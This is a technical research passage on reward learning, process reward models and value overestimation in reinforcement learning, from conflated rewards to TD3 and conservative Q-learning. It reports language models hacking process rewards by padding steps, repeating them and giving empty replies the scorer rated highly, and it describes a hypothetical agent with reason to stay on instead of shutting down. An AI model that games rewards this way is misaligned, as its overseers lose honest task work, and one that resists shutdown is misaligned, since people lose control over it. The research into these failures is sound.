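Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the confusion of value with reward is complete. It assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that the data are unlimited. The reward of the shared starting state then cancels, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. Because the algorithm treats that difference as a difference in reward, the function it learns equals V\* plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

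By Theorem 3, an agent trained on such a function in the three-state example always learns the worst policy if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. With M = 20, the learned reward measured from the common state is about 18.6 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and 0.38 for the intended cycle. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value, which by Theorem 1 can still lead to a bad policy.

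The closest thing to real evidence comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Both behaviors fit the theory, but nobody measured how much the learned reward conflated value with reward in either game.

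Hand-written rewards have failed in a similar way. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a boat-racing agent that drove round the same intermediate targets without finishing the lap.

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder learns from professional transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The reward ends when a cured patient leaves, so the system keeps prompting one-minute abstentions and never builds up to longer ones. In the second, people want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward includes credit for steps towards shutdown, so the agent has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. This differs from the usual argument, in which an agent avoids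 shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal.

The paper proves Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leaves a general theorem to future work. According to the paper, its definition is also probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The paper contains no new training experiments. It shows that a small amount of correct value can be disastrous, but not how often real environments meet the conditions for this.

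Marklund and Van Roy suggested in 2024 changing the model of human choice so that the algorithm scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns the reward and the value as separate functions. Another possible remedy uses the optimal advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), as the reward. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the worked example, staying at the instrumental goal would earn about −1.19 per step, and following the intended cycle would earn 0. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that this reward preserves the optimal policies, but their agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

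### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

The same problem arises when language models are trained with process reward models. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, whereas an outcome reward covers only the final answer. Some developers train the process reward model on human judgements of whether each step is correct. Others estimate a step's score by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer, which makes the score a value estimate.

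Before using these models in training, researchers used them to choose among finished solutions, typically ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Standard reinforcement learning adds the step scores together instead. If every step scores 0.9, a 5-step solution totals 4.5, and the same solution padded to 20 steps totals 18.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding up the scores caused the problem. They trained language models on about 8,000 maths problems with the same process reward model, but combined its scores using either the usual sum or the minimum. With the minimum, each step up to the worst one received the worst step's score and later steps received nothing, so extra steps could not raise the total.

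With the sum, training of the main 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at about step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before training. Cheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the opening steps of a solution, in which the model plans its approach. These steps scored well, and the model learned to produce them without going on to solve the problem. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best version reached 49.3%.

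The process reward model was the same in both cases, so the comparison is good evidence that summation caused the early collapse. However, the process reward model still made errors under the new rule. At about step 270, the model trained with the minimum began to give empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you.", which the process reward model rated highly. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the best average to 53.3%.

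Other papers report similar behaviour. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps, and proposes a way to bound the total reward. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models often "farm" step rewards by repeating early steps that earn partial credit. Its remedy is to deduct 0.3 from the score of a solution that keeps repeating itself without reaching the right answer. This works only if the scorer detects the repetition, whereas a telescoping reward would give no net gain for repeating steps.

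Some recent surveys treat the way rewards are combined as a cause of the problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding about summation and warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists biased credit assignment among the sources of reward hacking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It says process reward models are harder to exploit than outcome rewards and directly apply potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same. But this guarantee holds only if the model's reward is the discounted change in the score from one step to the next. It does not cover systems that add up the scores themselves, as in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

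### Rewarding a robot for progress

In robotics, a learned reward model often estimates from camera images how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers differ on how to turn this estimate into a reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change in progress to the environment's reward, as potential-based shaping requires. *DenseReward* (2026) adds the progress score itself after every five actions. *Reward-Zero* (2026) allows either the level of progress or the change in it as the base reward, although the two create different incentives.

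Adding the level does not always cause trouble. *DenseReward* scales the progress scores so that their total stays comparable to the reward for completing the task, and it reports results as good as or better than those from training on success alone. If success ends the episode, a robot gains by waiting just short of the goal only when the remaining progress scores would add up to more than the success reward. In a short episode with small scores, they may not add up to that much.

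Even the change in progress can go wrong if the designer leaves out the discount. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, analyse an agent that receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step but still discounts its future rewards by γ. Each progress estimate then enters the total with a slightly larger weight than it leaves with, and the sum over an endless episode is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

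The agent is again collecting progress levels, only scaled down. Suppose a robot is at 80% progress, and its last move succeeds half the time and otherwise returns it to zero permanently. If the change in progress is its only reward and γ is close to 1, attempting the move yields 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3 on average, while holding still yields 0. With a reward of 1 for success and correct shaping, attempting the move would be worth 0.5 more than holding still.

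Tan and colleagues observed this kind of stagnation on real robots. With potential-based shaping, their system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on three tasks. Without it, the success rate fell to 41.3%, and the robots reached states that were nearly good enough and stopped there.

Shaping of this kind protects the robot's objective only if the success reward is sound. *Dream2Reward* (2026) points out that a progress estimate may stay high after an incorrect move. To let robots learn without supervision, Tan and colleagues also use their progress model to decide when a task is complete, and give the success reward of 1 whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95. The shaping terms cancel but the success reward does not, so a robot that reaches a state wrongly rated at 0.95 receives the full reward for an unfinished task. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model judged the outcome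 correctly in 167.

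## Why does the actor push the critic's estimates too high?

A critic overrates some states and underrates others. These errors usually don't balance out, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, and an action is more likely to have a high rating if the critic overestimates it. The actor can then score well through the critic's errors instead of by earning reward. This is called critic exploitation, though the term doesn't imply any intention on the actor's part.

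Even if the critic stays fixed, the actor can choose inputs whose value the critic overestimates.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the effect in Q-learning, a method that has a critic but no separate actor. The agent estimates the value of every action and updates each estimate using the highest one in the next state:

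Q̂(s,a) ← r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′)

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so using the maximum overestimates the next state's value.

Each update, or backup, passes this bias on to an earlier state, whose estimate then enters other backups. If fresh errors of the same size arise at every backup, the bias B settles where B = γ(B + 1.54), which gives

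B = 1.54γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 152, although no action in the example ever earns anything.

This example is an extreme case because it assumes that fresh, independent errors enter at every backup. An agent that stores its estimates in a table and changes them in small steps averages much of the noise away. A neural network's errors last longer, but similar actions tend to share them, so the errors for ten actions are not ten independent draws. The example also assumes that every state offers ten equally good actions.

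Ties between actions make the bias as large as possible. For errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, Thrun and Schwartz show that a single backup with n equally good actions adds an average bias of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bias is zero if the best action's value is so far above the second best's that their ranges of error don't overlap. The bias should therefore cause more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

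This bias accumulates with distance from the reward, so it can change the agent's choices, which an equal overestimate everywhere would not. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1. The last action before the goal has a value of 1 and the one before that γ, so estimates should rise as the agent approaches. If the maximum adds c to the next estimate, the earlier action's estimate becomes γ(1 + c), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/(1 + c). The agent then rates a position further from the goal above a nearer one. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this can happen at any γ above about 0.94.

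Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The best of their six learning methods failed completely at γ = 0.98. In one of the weaker methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be higher than 1.

### Why small steps are enough

The actor in DDPG or soft actor-critic cannot compare every action, because there are infinitely many. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) describes such an actor as approximating the maximum. But the actor does this in small steps up the slope of the critic's estimate, and it is less obvious that a single step produces the same bias.

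In the steering example, the true value of action a was 2.5 + 0.5a. Suppose the actor chooses a = 0, where the critic's estimate of 2.5 is correct, but the critic's slope is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The actor then changes a by 0.1 times the critic's slope.

| Critic's slope | New action | Estimate | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.725 | 2.575 | 0.15 |
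| −0.5 | −0.05 | 2.525 | 2.475 | 0.05 |

The estimate is too high in both cases because the actor moves in whichever direction the estimate rises. At an action fixed in advance, such as a = 0.1, the two possible errors would be +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel. When the errors in the slope average zero, the average overestimate after one step equals the step size times the variance of those errors, which here is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

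Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove a more general result for deterministic actors. They compare two small updates of equal length from the same policy. One follows the critic's slope and gives a policy π̂, and the other follows the slope of the true value and gives a policy π\*. With Q as the value function before the update, and all quantities averaged over states, the proof is a chain of three inequalities:

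Q̂(s,π̂(s)) ≥ Q̂(s,π\*(s)) ≥ Q(s,π\*(s)) ≥ Q(s,π̂(s))

The first inequality holds because, for a small enough step, no direction raises the critic's estimate faster than the direction of its gradient. The third holds for the same reason, with the true value in place of the estimate. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that the critic does not underestimate the value of the policy the actor actually adopts.

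The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic's average estimate is at least as high as the true value at π\*, the policy that a perfect critic would have produced. This can fail even when the actor moves in the right direction. If the critic's slope in the steering example were 0.2, then after a step of 0.1 the estimate would be 2.52, below the true value of 2.55. The proof therefore doesn't show that every update leads to overestimation, nor does it give the size of the bias. If the two updates can differ in length, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that the critic is correct on average at every policy along the first stretch towards π\*.

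A single update may add very little overestimation, but the critic's next target includes its estimate for the actor's new action. The overestimate therefore spreads to earlier states, and the actor then updates again to increase the critic's new estimates.

To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the current policy's average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. Those episodes started from states in the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the critic trains. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

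Higher estimates can accompany worse behaviour. Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, trained several algorithms on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. DDPG's value estimates rose far above those of the other algorithms, but its average score was 303, compared with 3,541 for a version designed to reduce overestimation.

### An exact condition for unearned gains

The identity that Wen and colleagues derived for the gap between the actor's objective and its true return also shows where the actor can gain without earning more reward. It uses the Bellman residual, which is the average TD error for an action when the actor also chooses the next action a′:

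δ̄(s,a) = E[r + γQ̂(s′,a′)] − Q̂(s,a)

Along the actor's path from a starting state s₀, the discounted residuals telescope as TD errors do. If the estimates stay bounded, only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

E[δ̄₀ + γδ̄₁ + γ²δ̄₂ + …] = J(π) − E[Q̂(s₀,a₀)]

J(π) is the actor's true expected return, and E[Q̂(s₀,a₀)] is the objective that it maximises. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum can be replaced by a weighted average of the residual over the states and actions that the actor visits, written E_π[δ̄]:

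J(π) − E[Q̂(s₀,a₀)] = E_π[δ̄]/(1 − γ)

The actor's score therefore exceeds its return exactly when this average residual is negative. If the score starts out accurate, the actor can raise it without earning more only by visiting states and actions with negative residuals. If the score starts out too low, shrinking the positive average residual also raises it, but only towards the return that the actor already earns.

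The negative residual can appear after the step where the actor makes its choice. In the left-right example, the critic estimates the left state at 5 instead of 2. If it also rates the action "left" at 5, the residual for that action is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. The residual of −3 appears later, when the reward of 2 arrives, so the residual at the moment of choice doesn't reveal the overestimate.

A small residual at each step can add up to a large overestimate. Suppose an agent waits forever in a state that earns nothing, so the true value of waiting is 0, but the critic estimates it at 10. With γ = 0.99, the residual at every step is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. The discounted sum of these residuals is −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10, which accounts for the full overestimate of 10.

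Training reduces the critic's squared residual on data from the replay buffer, but the identity concerns the current actor's behaviour. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) points out that the actor's new actions can differ greatly from those in the buffer. A low training error therefore doesn't rule out large overestimates, at least until the agent tries the new actions and the critic learns from the results.

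To estimate their correction to soft actor-critic, Wen and colleagues treat the residual as a reward and train a second critic to predict its discounted sum, so that visiting overestimated states incurs a penalty. The corrected version learned faster even when ordinary soft actor-critic received ten critic updates for each actor update. However, they had to cap large residuals to keep the second critic stable, and the second critic is also a learned estimate that can be wrong. (The same paper also treats the actor and critic as leader and follower in a game, an approach that takes into account the actor's influence on the critic.)

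### Taking the lower of two estimates

For discrete actions, the classic remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. This method, double Q-learning, removes the bias in the ten-action example if the two sets have independent errors, because the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0. Double DQN, a neural-network version, uses a delayed copy of the critic as the second set instead of training another critic.

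When Fujimoto and colleagues adapted Double DQN to actor-critic learning, the resulting method overestimated values about as much as DDPG, because the actor changed so slowly that the critic and its delayed copy gave nearly the same estimates. Using two actors and two critics reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, since both critics learned from the same replay buffer and each helped set the other's targets.

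They therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which trains both critics towards a target based on the lower estimate:

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′))

A single actor chooses the next action, a′, and learns from the first critic alone. An overestimate of the value of a′ now enters the target only if both critics overestimate that value.

The ten-action example shows the benefit and the drawback of taking the minimum. The last column again rests on the extreme assumption that fresh errors arise at every backup.

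| Estimate used in the target | Bias before discounting | Accumulated bias, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, its highest-rated action | +1.54 | +152 |
| Lower of two independent critics, first critic's highest-rated action | −0.05 | −4.7 |
| Lower of two independent critics, action chosen at random | −0.56 | −56 |
| Lower of two critics with identical errors, highest-rated action | +1.54 | +152 |

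When two critics make independent errors, taking the minimum of their estimates almost exactly offsets the actor's selection of overestimated actions. If the actor doesn't select for errors, the minimum causes underestimation. If both critics make the same errors, taking the minimum doesn't reduce overestimation. In practice, the critics' errors are partly correlated, because the critics start from different random parameters but learn from the same data.

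### Slowing down the targets and the actor

The full algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), combines the minimum with ways of reducing the errors themselves. One of these is the target network, a technique that researchers already used in deep Q-learning. The training target comes from a copy of the critic whose parameters θ′ slowly follow the current parameters θ:

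θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

TD3 sets τ to 0.005, so the copy takes about 138 updates to move halfway to a critic that has stopped changing. The slow update keeps a sudden error in the critic from immediately entering its training targets, but it also delays real improvements.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested on Hopper how much of the instability came from the actor. When they kept the policy fixed, the critic's value estimates converged to similar levels whether the target network changed quickly or slowly. When the actor was also learning to maximize those estimates, a rapidly changing target network made them diverge.

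TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so the critic can reduce its errors before the actor responds to them. A longer delay might reduce the errors further, but it would leave the actor with too few updates to learn the task. The last technique, target policy smoothing, adds a little random noise to the action used to compute the target. A narrow peak in the estimate then raises the target less, because most nearby actions fall outside it.

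Fujimoto and colleagues removed each component in turn to see how much it contributed. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, where higher is better.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,695 | 3,754 |
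| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Minimum only | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,818 |
| None of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

On Ant, most of the improvement comes from using the lower of the two critics' estimates. On HalfCheetah, TD3 scored slightly higher without this step, and adding only this step to the basic algorithm reduced the score by almost a quarter.

### Underestimation as the price

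Fujimoto and colleagues accept underestimation as the lesser problem. The actor avoids underestimated actions, so their low values rarely enter later targets, but it favours overestimated ones, which spreads their errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches taking the minimum of two critics' estimates for this reason. It describes underestimation as usually less dangerous because it may slow improvement, while overestimation drives the actor towards actions that only appear valuable.

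Slow improvement can still be a problem. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021) warn in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* that an agent may neglect a good action for a long time if the critics underestimate it. As long as the agent doesn't try the action, it collects no evidence that the estimate is too low.

They also calculate when the minimum goes too far. Suppose both critics overestimate by ε on average, and their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The average error of the minimum is then

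ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

where π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. The minimum underestimates when the second term is larger than ε. For independent errors, this happens once σ exceeds about 1.8ε. At a correlation of 0.9, σ has to exceed about 5.6ε. Making the critics more alike therefore reduces underestimation, but it also weakens the protection against overestimation.

Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's estimates with actual returns and found that the critics overestimated at first and later underestimated. The gap kept growing on Ant but levelled off on other tasks. To reduce the underestimation, they add a third critic and use min(max(Q̂₁, Q̂₂), Q̂₃). If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1 and the actor does no selection, this reduces the underestimation from 0.56 to 0.28. They report better results than TD3 on 12 control tasks.

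Other methods let developers adjust the amount of pessimism. One uses the average estimate of an ensemble of critics minus β times the standard deviation of their estimates. With two critics and β = 1, this equals the lower of the two estimates, and a smaller β makes the result less pessimistic. Truncated quantile critics (TQC) trains several critics to predict a range of possible returns, pools the predictions and discards the highest ones before computing the target. According to Dorka and colleagues, TQC performs very well, but developers have to choose how many predictions to discard for each task.

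Trying several settings is expensive on a real robot, so Dorka and colleagues adjust the setting during training. They discard more predictions when the critics' estimates are above recent returns and fewer when the estimates are below. They report that this performed as well as TQC with the best fixed setting for each task. However, the method needs recent returns from the current policy, and it makes one correction for the whole task, even though some states may need more pessimism than others.

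More critics also take more computation. In Hwang and Hong's experiments, adding a second critic to DDPG and taking the minimum of the two estimates increased training time on Ant from 8,364 to 11,576 seconds, or by about 38%.

### A critic trained to estimate low

Hwang and Hong replace the second critic with a network that they call a protester, which learns a deliberately low value for each state. Its training penalises a value that is too high 99 times as heavily as one that is too low. This makes it settle near the bottom of the range of the critic's estimates for recorded actions, a quantity known as a low expectile. The training target then combines the two:

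y = r + γ[(1 − ω)Q̂(s′,a′) + ωV_low(s′)]

The weight ω sets the amount of pessimism. Hwang and Hong chose 0.2 for DDPG and TD3, 0.13 for soft actor-critic and 0.01 for TQC, which already discards high estimates.

DDPG's average score across five simulated robots was 3,433 without a remedy, 5,193 with the minimum of two critics and 5,855 with the protester. The protester also raised TD3's average from 5,659 to 5,940. Each task had only five training runs, the results varied widely between runs, and Hwang and Hong chose ω based on their own experiments. On HalfCheetah, DDPG scored higher without a remedy than with either one.

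The protester also differs from a measure of the critic's uncertainty, because its value is low wherever some recorded actions have low estimates, even if all the critic's estimates are correct. A state with one excellent action and several disastrous ones therefore loses value even if the actor reliably chooses the excellent one. Hwang and Hong regard this as useful caution for agents that may sometimes take an action they did not intend, but as a correction for overestimation it may penalise the wrong states.

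### Is pessimism necessary?

Regularising the critic's network makes extreme estimates less likely, whereas pessimistic targets lower the estimates without preventing large errors. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard average and spread, which makes it harder for an unusual action to drive them to extreme levels. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, and so limits how steep the slope that the actor follows can be.

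Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared the two approaches in soft actor-critic. They tested 64 combinations of pessimistic targets, network regularisation and methods for keeping a network able to learn, such as periodically resetting its parameters. They ran each combination ten times on 14 simulated tasks, half from a benchmark of mostly locomotion tasks and half from the robot-arm benchmark MetaWorld.

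Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it. In networks that already had normalisation or resets, pessimistic targets often lowered performance. This suggests that much of the overestimation came from how the critic's network behaved during training, and that normalisation and resets had already removed some of the error that pessimistic targets are meant to correct.

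The advantage varied from task to task. Clipped double Q-learning helped in locomotion but considerably hurt performance in MetaWorld. Layer normalisation was essential on the hardest locomotion tasks, which use a simulated dog, but performed poorly in MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation did better. One pessimistic method that adjusts β during training was also effective in locomotion. Nauman and colleagues tested only soft actor-critic, on tasks where the agent receives direct measurements of its body instead of camera images.

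Less overestimation does not always mean better performance. Across the experiments of Nauman and colleagues, overestimation was the measure most closely linked to poor scores, but not on the dog tasks, where the overestimates were largest. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returned to two separately trained critics for discrete actions. Its method outperformed Double DQN, but the paper also found that lower estimates did not necessarily improve performance. The network's architecture, its training data and the number of updates per step affect both overestimation and learning in general, so a change that helps one can hurt the other.

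The type of normalisation and its settings also matter. Batch normalisation rescales signals using statistics from a group of examples. It improved learning in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* when the critic used stored statistics during the actor's updates. When the critic recalculated the statistics during those updates, its value errors became much larger and performance fell.

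Researchers still use both approaches. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) applies the minimum to critics that predict a distribution of returns, by training on the distribution with the lower average. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) combines pessimistic targets with layer normalisation and a target network. Unlike TD3, it also trains the actor on the pessimistic estimate. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) regularises the critic's weights directly.

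Pessimism is most justified when the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), it is often necessary if the recordings cover only some states and actions, because it keeps the agent close to what they cover. An actor trained on such data can move towards an overestimated action without the agent ever carrying it out, so no lower-than-estimated return enters the data to correct the estimate.

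## When does new experience correct an inflated estimate?

An agent only sees the results of actions it takes, so the actor's choices determine which experience the critic learns from. If the agent tries an overestimated action, the results can correct the estimate. The estimate may stay inflated if the agent never tries the action, or if the critic's training target is wrong.

### Trying the overestimated action

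Suppose the critic overestimates an action by 8, and each time the agent takes the action, the critic receives a target that is correct on average. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, leaving 8 × 0.9ⁿ after n updates, or about 0.97 after 20. The actor's preference for the action speeds up the correction because the agent takes the action more often. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimates can be useful when the agent can gather new experience, since they lead it to explore unfamiliar actions.

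The correction may stop before the error is gone. In the left-right example, the critic estimates the left state at 5, when its true value is 2, and the right state correctly at 3. An actor that always follows the higher estimate goes left 11 times, until the estimate for left falls to 2.94, and then always goes right. The estimate for left remains 0.94 too high, but this no longer affects the actor's choice.

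Underestimates can last much longer. Suppose the critic correctly estimates left at 2 but estimates right at 1 instead of 3. The same actor always goes left, so the critic never gets the experience it needs to correct its estimate for right. If the agent explores by going right in 5% of episodes, it needs seven visits to raise that estimate above 2, which takes about 140 episodes on average. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same asymmetry, in which an agent corrects overestimates by exploiting them but has to explore to correct underestimates.

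### When the target is also wrong

With bootstrapping, the target contains another estimate, so visiting a state can make its estimate worse. Suppose the first cell of the corridor starts with the correct estimate of 0.9, but the second starts at 3 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the estimates change as follows:

| Episode | Estimate, first cell | Error | Estimate, second cell | Error |
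|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.575 | 0.675 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The first cell's estimate is correct until the first visit makes it wrong, and it recovers only after the second cell's estimate has improved. The recovery is fairly quick because the agent passes through both cells in every episode.

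*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) examines cases where the agent visits the states where errors start less often than the states whose estimates depend on them. Its example is a tree with one starting state, two states below it and four final states, which hold the rewards. An agent that chooses at random updates the starting state in every episode, but each final state in only a quarter of them. The starting state therefore receives many updates towards targets that are still wrong. If the critic stores its estimates in a table, they all become correct eventually. But in a neural network, an update to one state also changes the estimates for similar states, which can undo earlier corrections.

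In one family of environments with 2ᴴ states, the number of training rounds needed provably grows at least in proportion to (1/γ)ᴴ, if the estimates converge at all. This holds even when the critic trains on every possible transition.

Their experiments used small environments with known true values, and again supplied all the transitions. In a one-step problem, where the target is the actual reward, errors fell where the policy went most often. With bootstrapped targets, errors in the most visited states tended to grow for long periods. The measure counted both overestimates and underestimates, so the result shows that experience can fail to correct a critic, but not that the critic's estimates stay too high.

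The DisCor method gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. It reached a final success rate 50% higher than soft actor-critic's on several robotic manipulation tasks and a benchmark of ten tasks learned together.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience. This is attractive in areas such as healthcare and robotics, where collecting new experience is costly, but it removes the usual correction for overestimates.

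Fujimoto, Meger and Precup use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates that arise when the current policy's states and actions differ from those in the data. The data may lack an action altogether or contain too few examples of its random outcomes. Even if the data include the action, it may be so rare that the critic's training gives it little weight.

Suppose a dataset contains a step from state A to state B that earns nothing, and only one action in B, which earns 3 and ends the episode. The critic estimates the value of another, untried action in B at 10. With γ = 0.9, if the actor chooses the untried action, the target for A becomes 9, whereas the recorded action would give only 2.7. Training moves the estimate for A to 9, where the TD error for the recorded step is zero, so the critic fits the data perfectly even though its estimate is inflated.

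The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose that raising the estimate for A by 1 also raises the estimate for the untried action by k, because the network generalises from one to the other. The target for A then rises by γk. If γk is greater than 1, the target rises by more than the estimate did, and with repeated training the estimates grow without limit. Dorka and colleagues list such over-generalisation among the possible causes of divergence.

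Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained DDPG agents on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agents never acted in the environment during training.

| Dataset | How it was collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All the experience of a DDPG agent that trained for a million steps with a lot of random exploration | Worse than the collecting agent, with highly unstable estimates |
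| Concurrent | Experience of another DDPG agent, with both agents learning from it at the same time | Worse than the collecting agent in every trial, with diverging estimates |
| Imitation | A million steps by a trained expert | Quickly abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn |

In the concurrent experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but the collecting agent's estimates remained stable.

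Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits the actor to actions similar to those in the data. A generative model proposes n likely actions for the current state, a second network adjusts each one by at most Φ, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is close to imitation. As n and Φ increase, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning and becomes more exposed to extrapolation error.

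On every task, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data. One dataset came from an expert that chose actions at random 30% of the time and added noise to the rest, and BCQ clearly outperformed that expert. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

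### Penalising actions that are rare in the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the actor free and changes the critic's training. In the compact form given by *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the critic minimises

½ E[(Q̂(s,a) − y)²] + α(E_actor[Q̂(s,a)] − E_data[Q̂(s,a)])

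where y is the usual bootstrapped target and α is the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions that the actor chooses and raises them for actions in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the first term acts as an anchor for recorded actions, so the penalty mainly affects the others.

When the critic stores its estimates in a table, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If an action makes up a share d(a) of the recorded actions in a state and the actor chooses it with probability π(a), the loss is lowest at

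Q̂(s,a) = y − α(π(a)/d(a) − 1)

Suppose the data contain two actions in a state, in proportions of 10% and 90%, and the actor chooses them in the opposite proportions. The penalty lowers the estimate for the action that is rarer in the data by 8α and raises the other by about 0.9α. Averaged over the actor's choices, the estimate falls by about 7.1α. This average reduction is zero if the actor's proportions match those in the data and positive otherwise.

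Later targets include the lowered estimates, so the reductions accumulate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the critic doesn't overestimate the actor's average value in any recorded state, though it may still overestimate the values of individual actions. Their derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, and they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

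The formula above would divide by zero for an action that never appears in the data. The practical version of CQL replaces the average over the actor's choices with log Σ exp Q̂(s,a), a smooth maximum. This penalty lowers the highest estimates most and has little effect on those that are already low.

The experiments show that the usual correction for overestimation can fail badly offline. The table gives the average predicted value minus the actual discounted return for several methods. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the actor close to the data.

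| Hopper dataset | CQL | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
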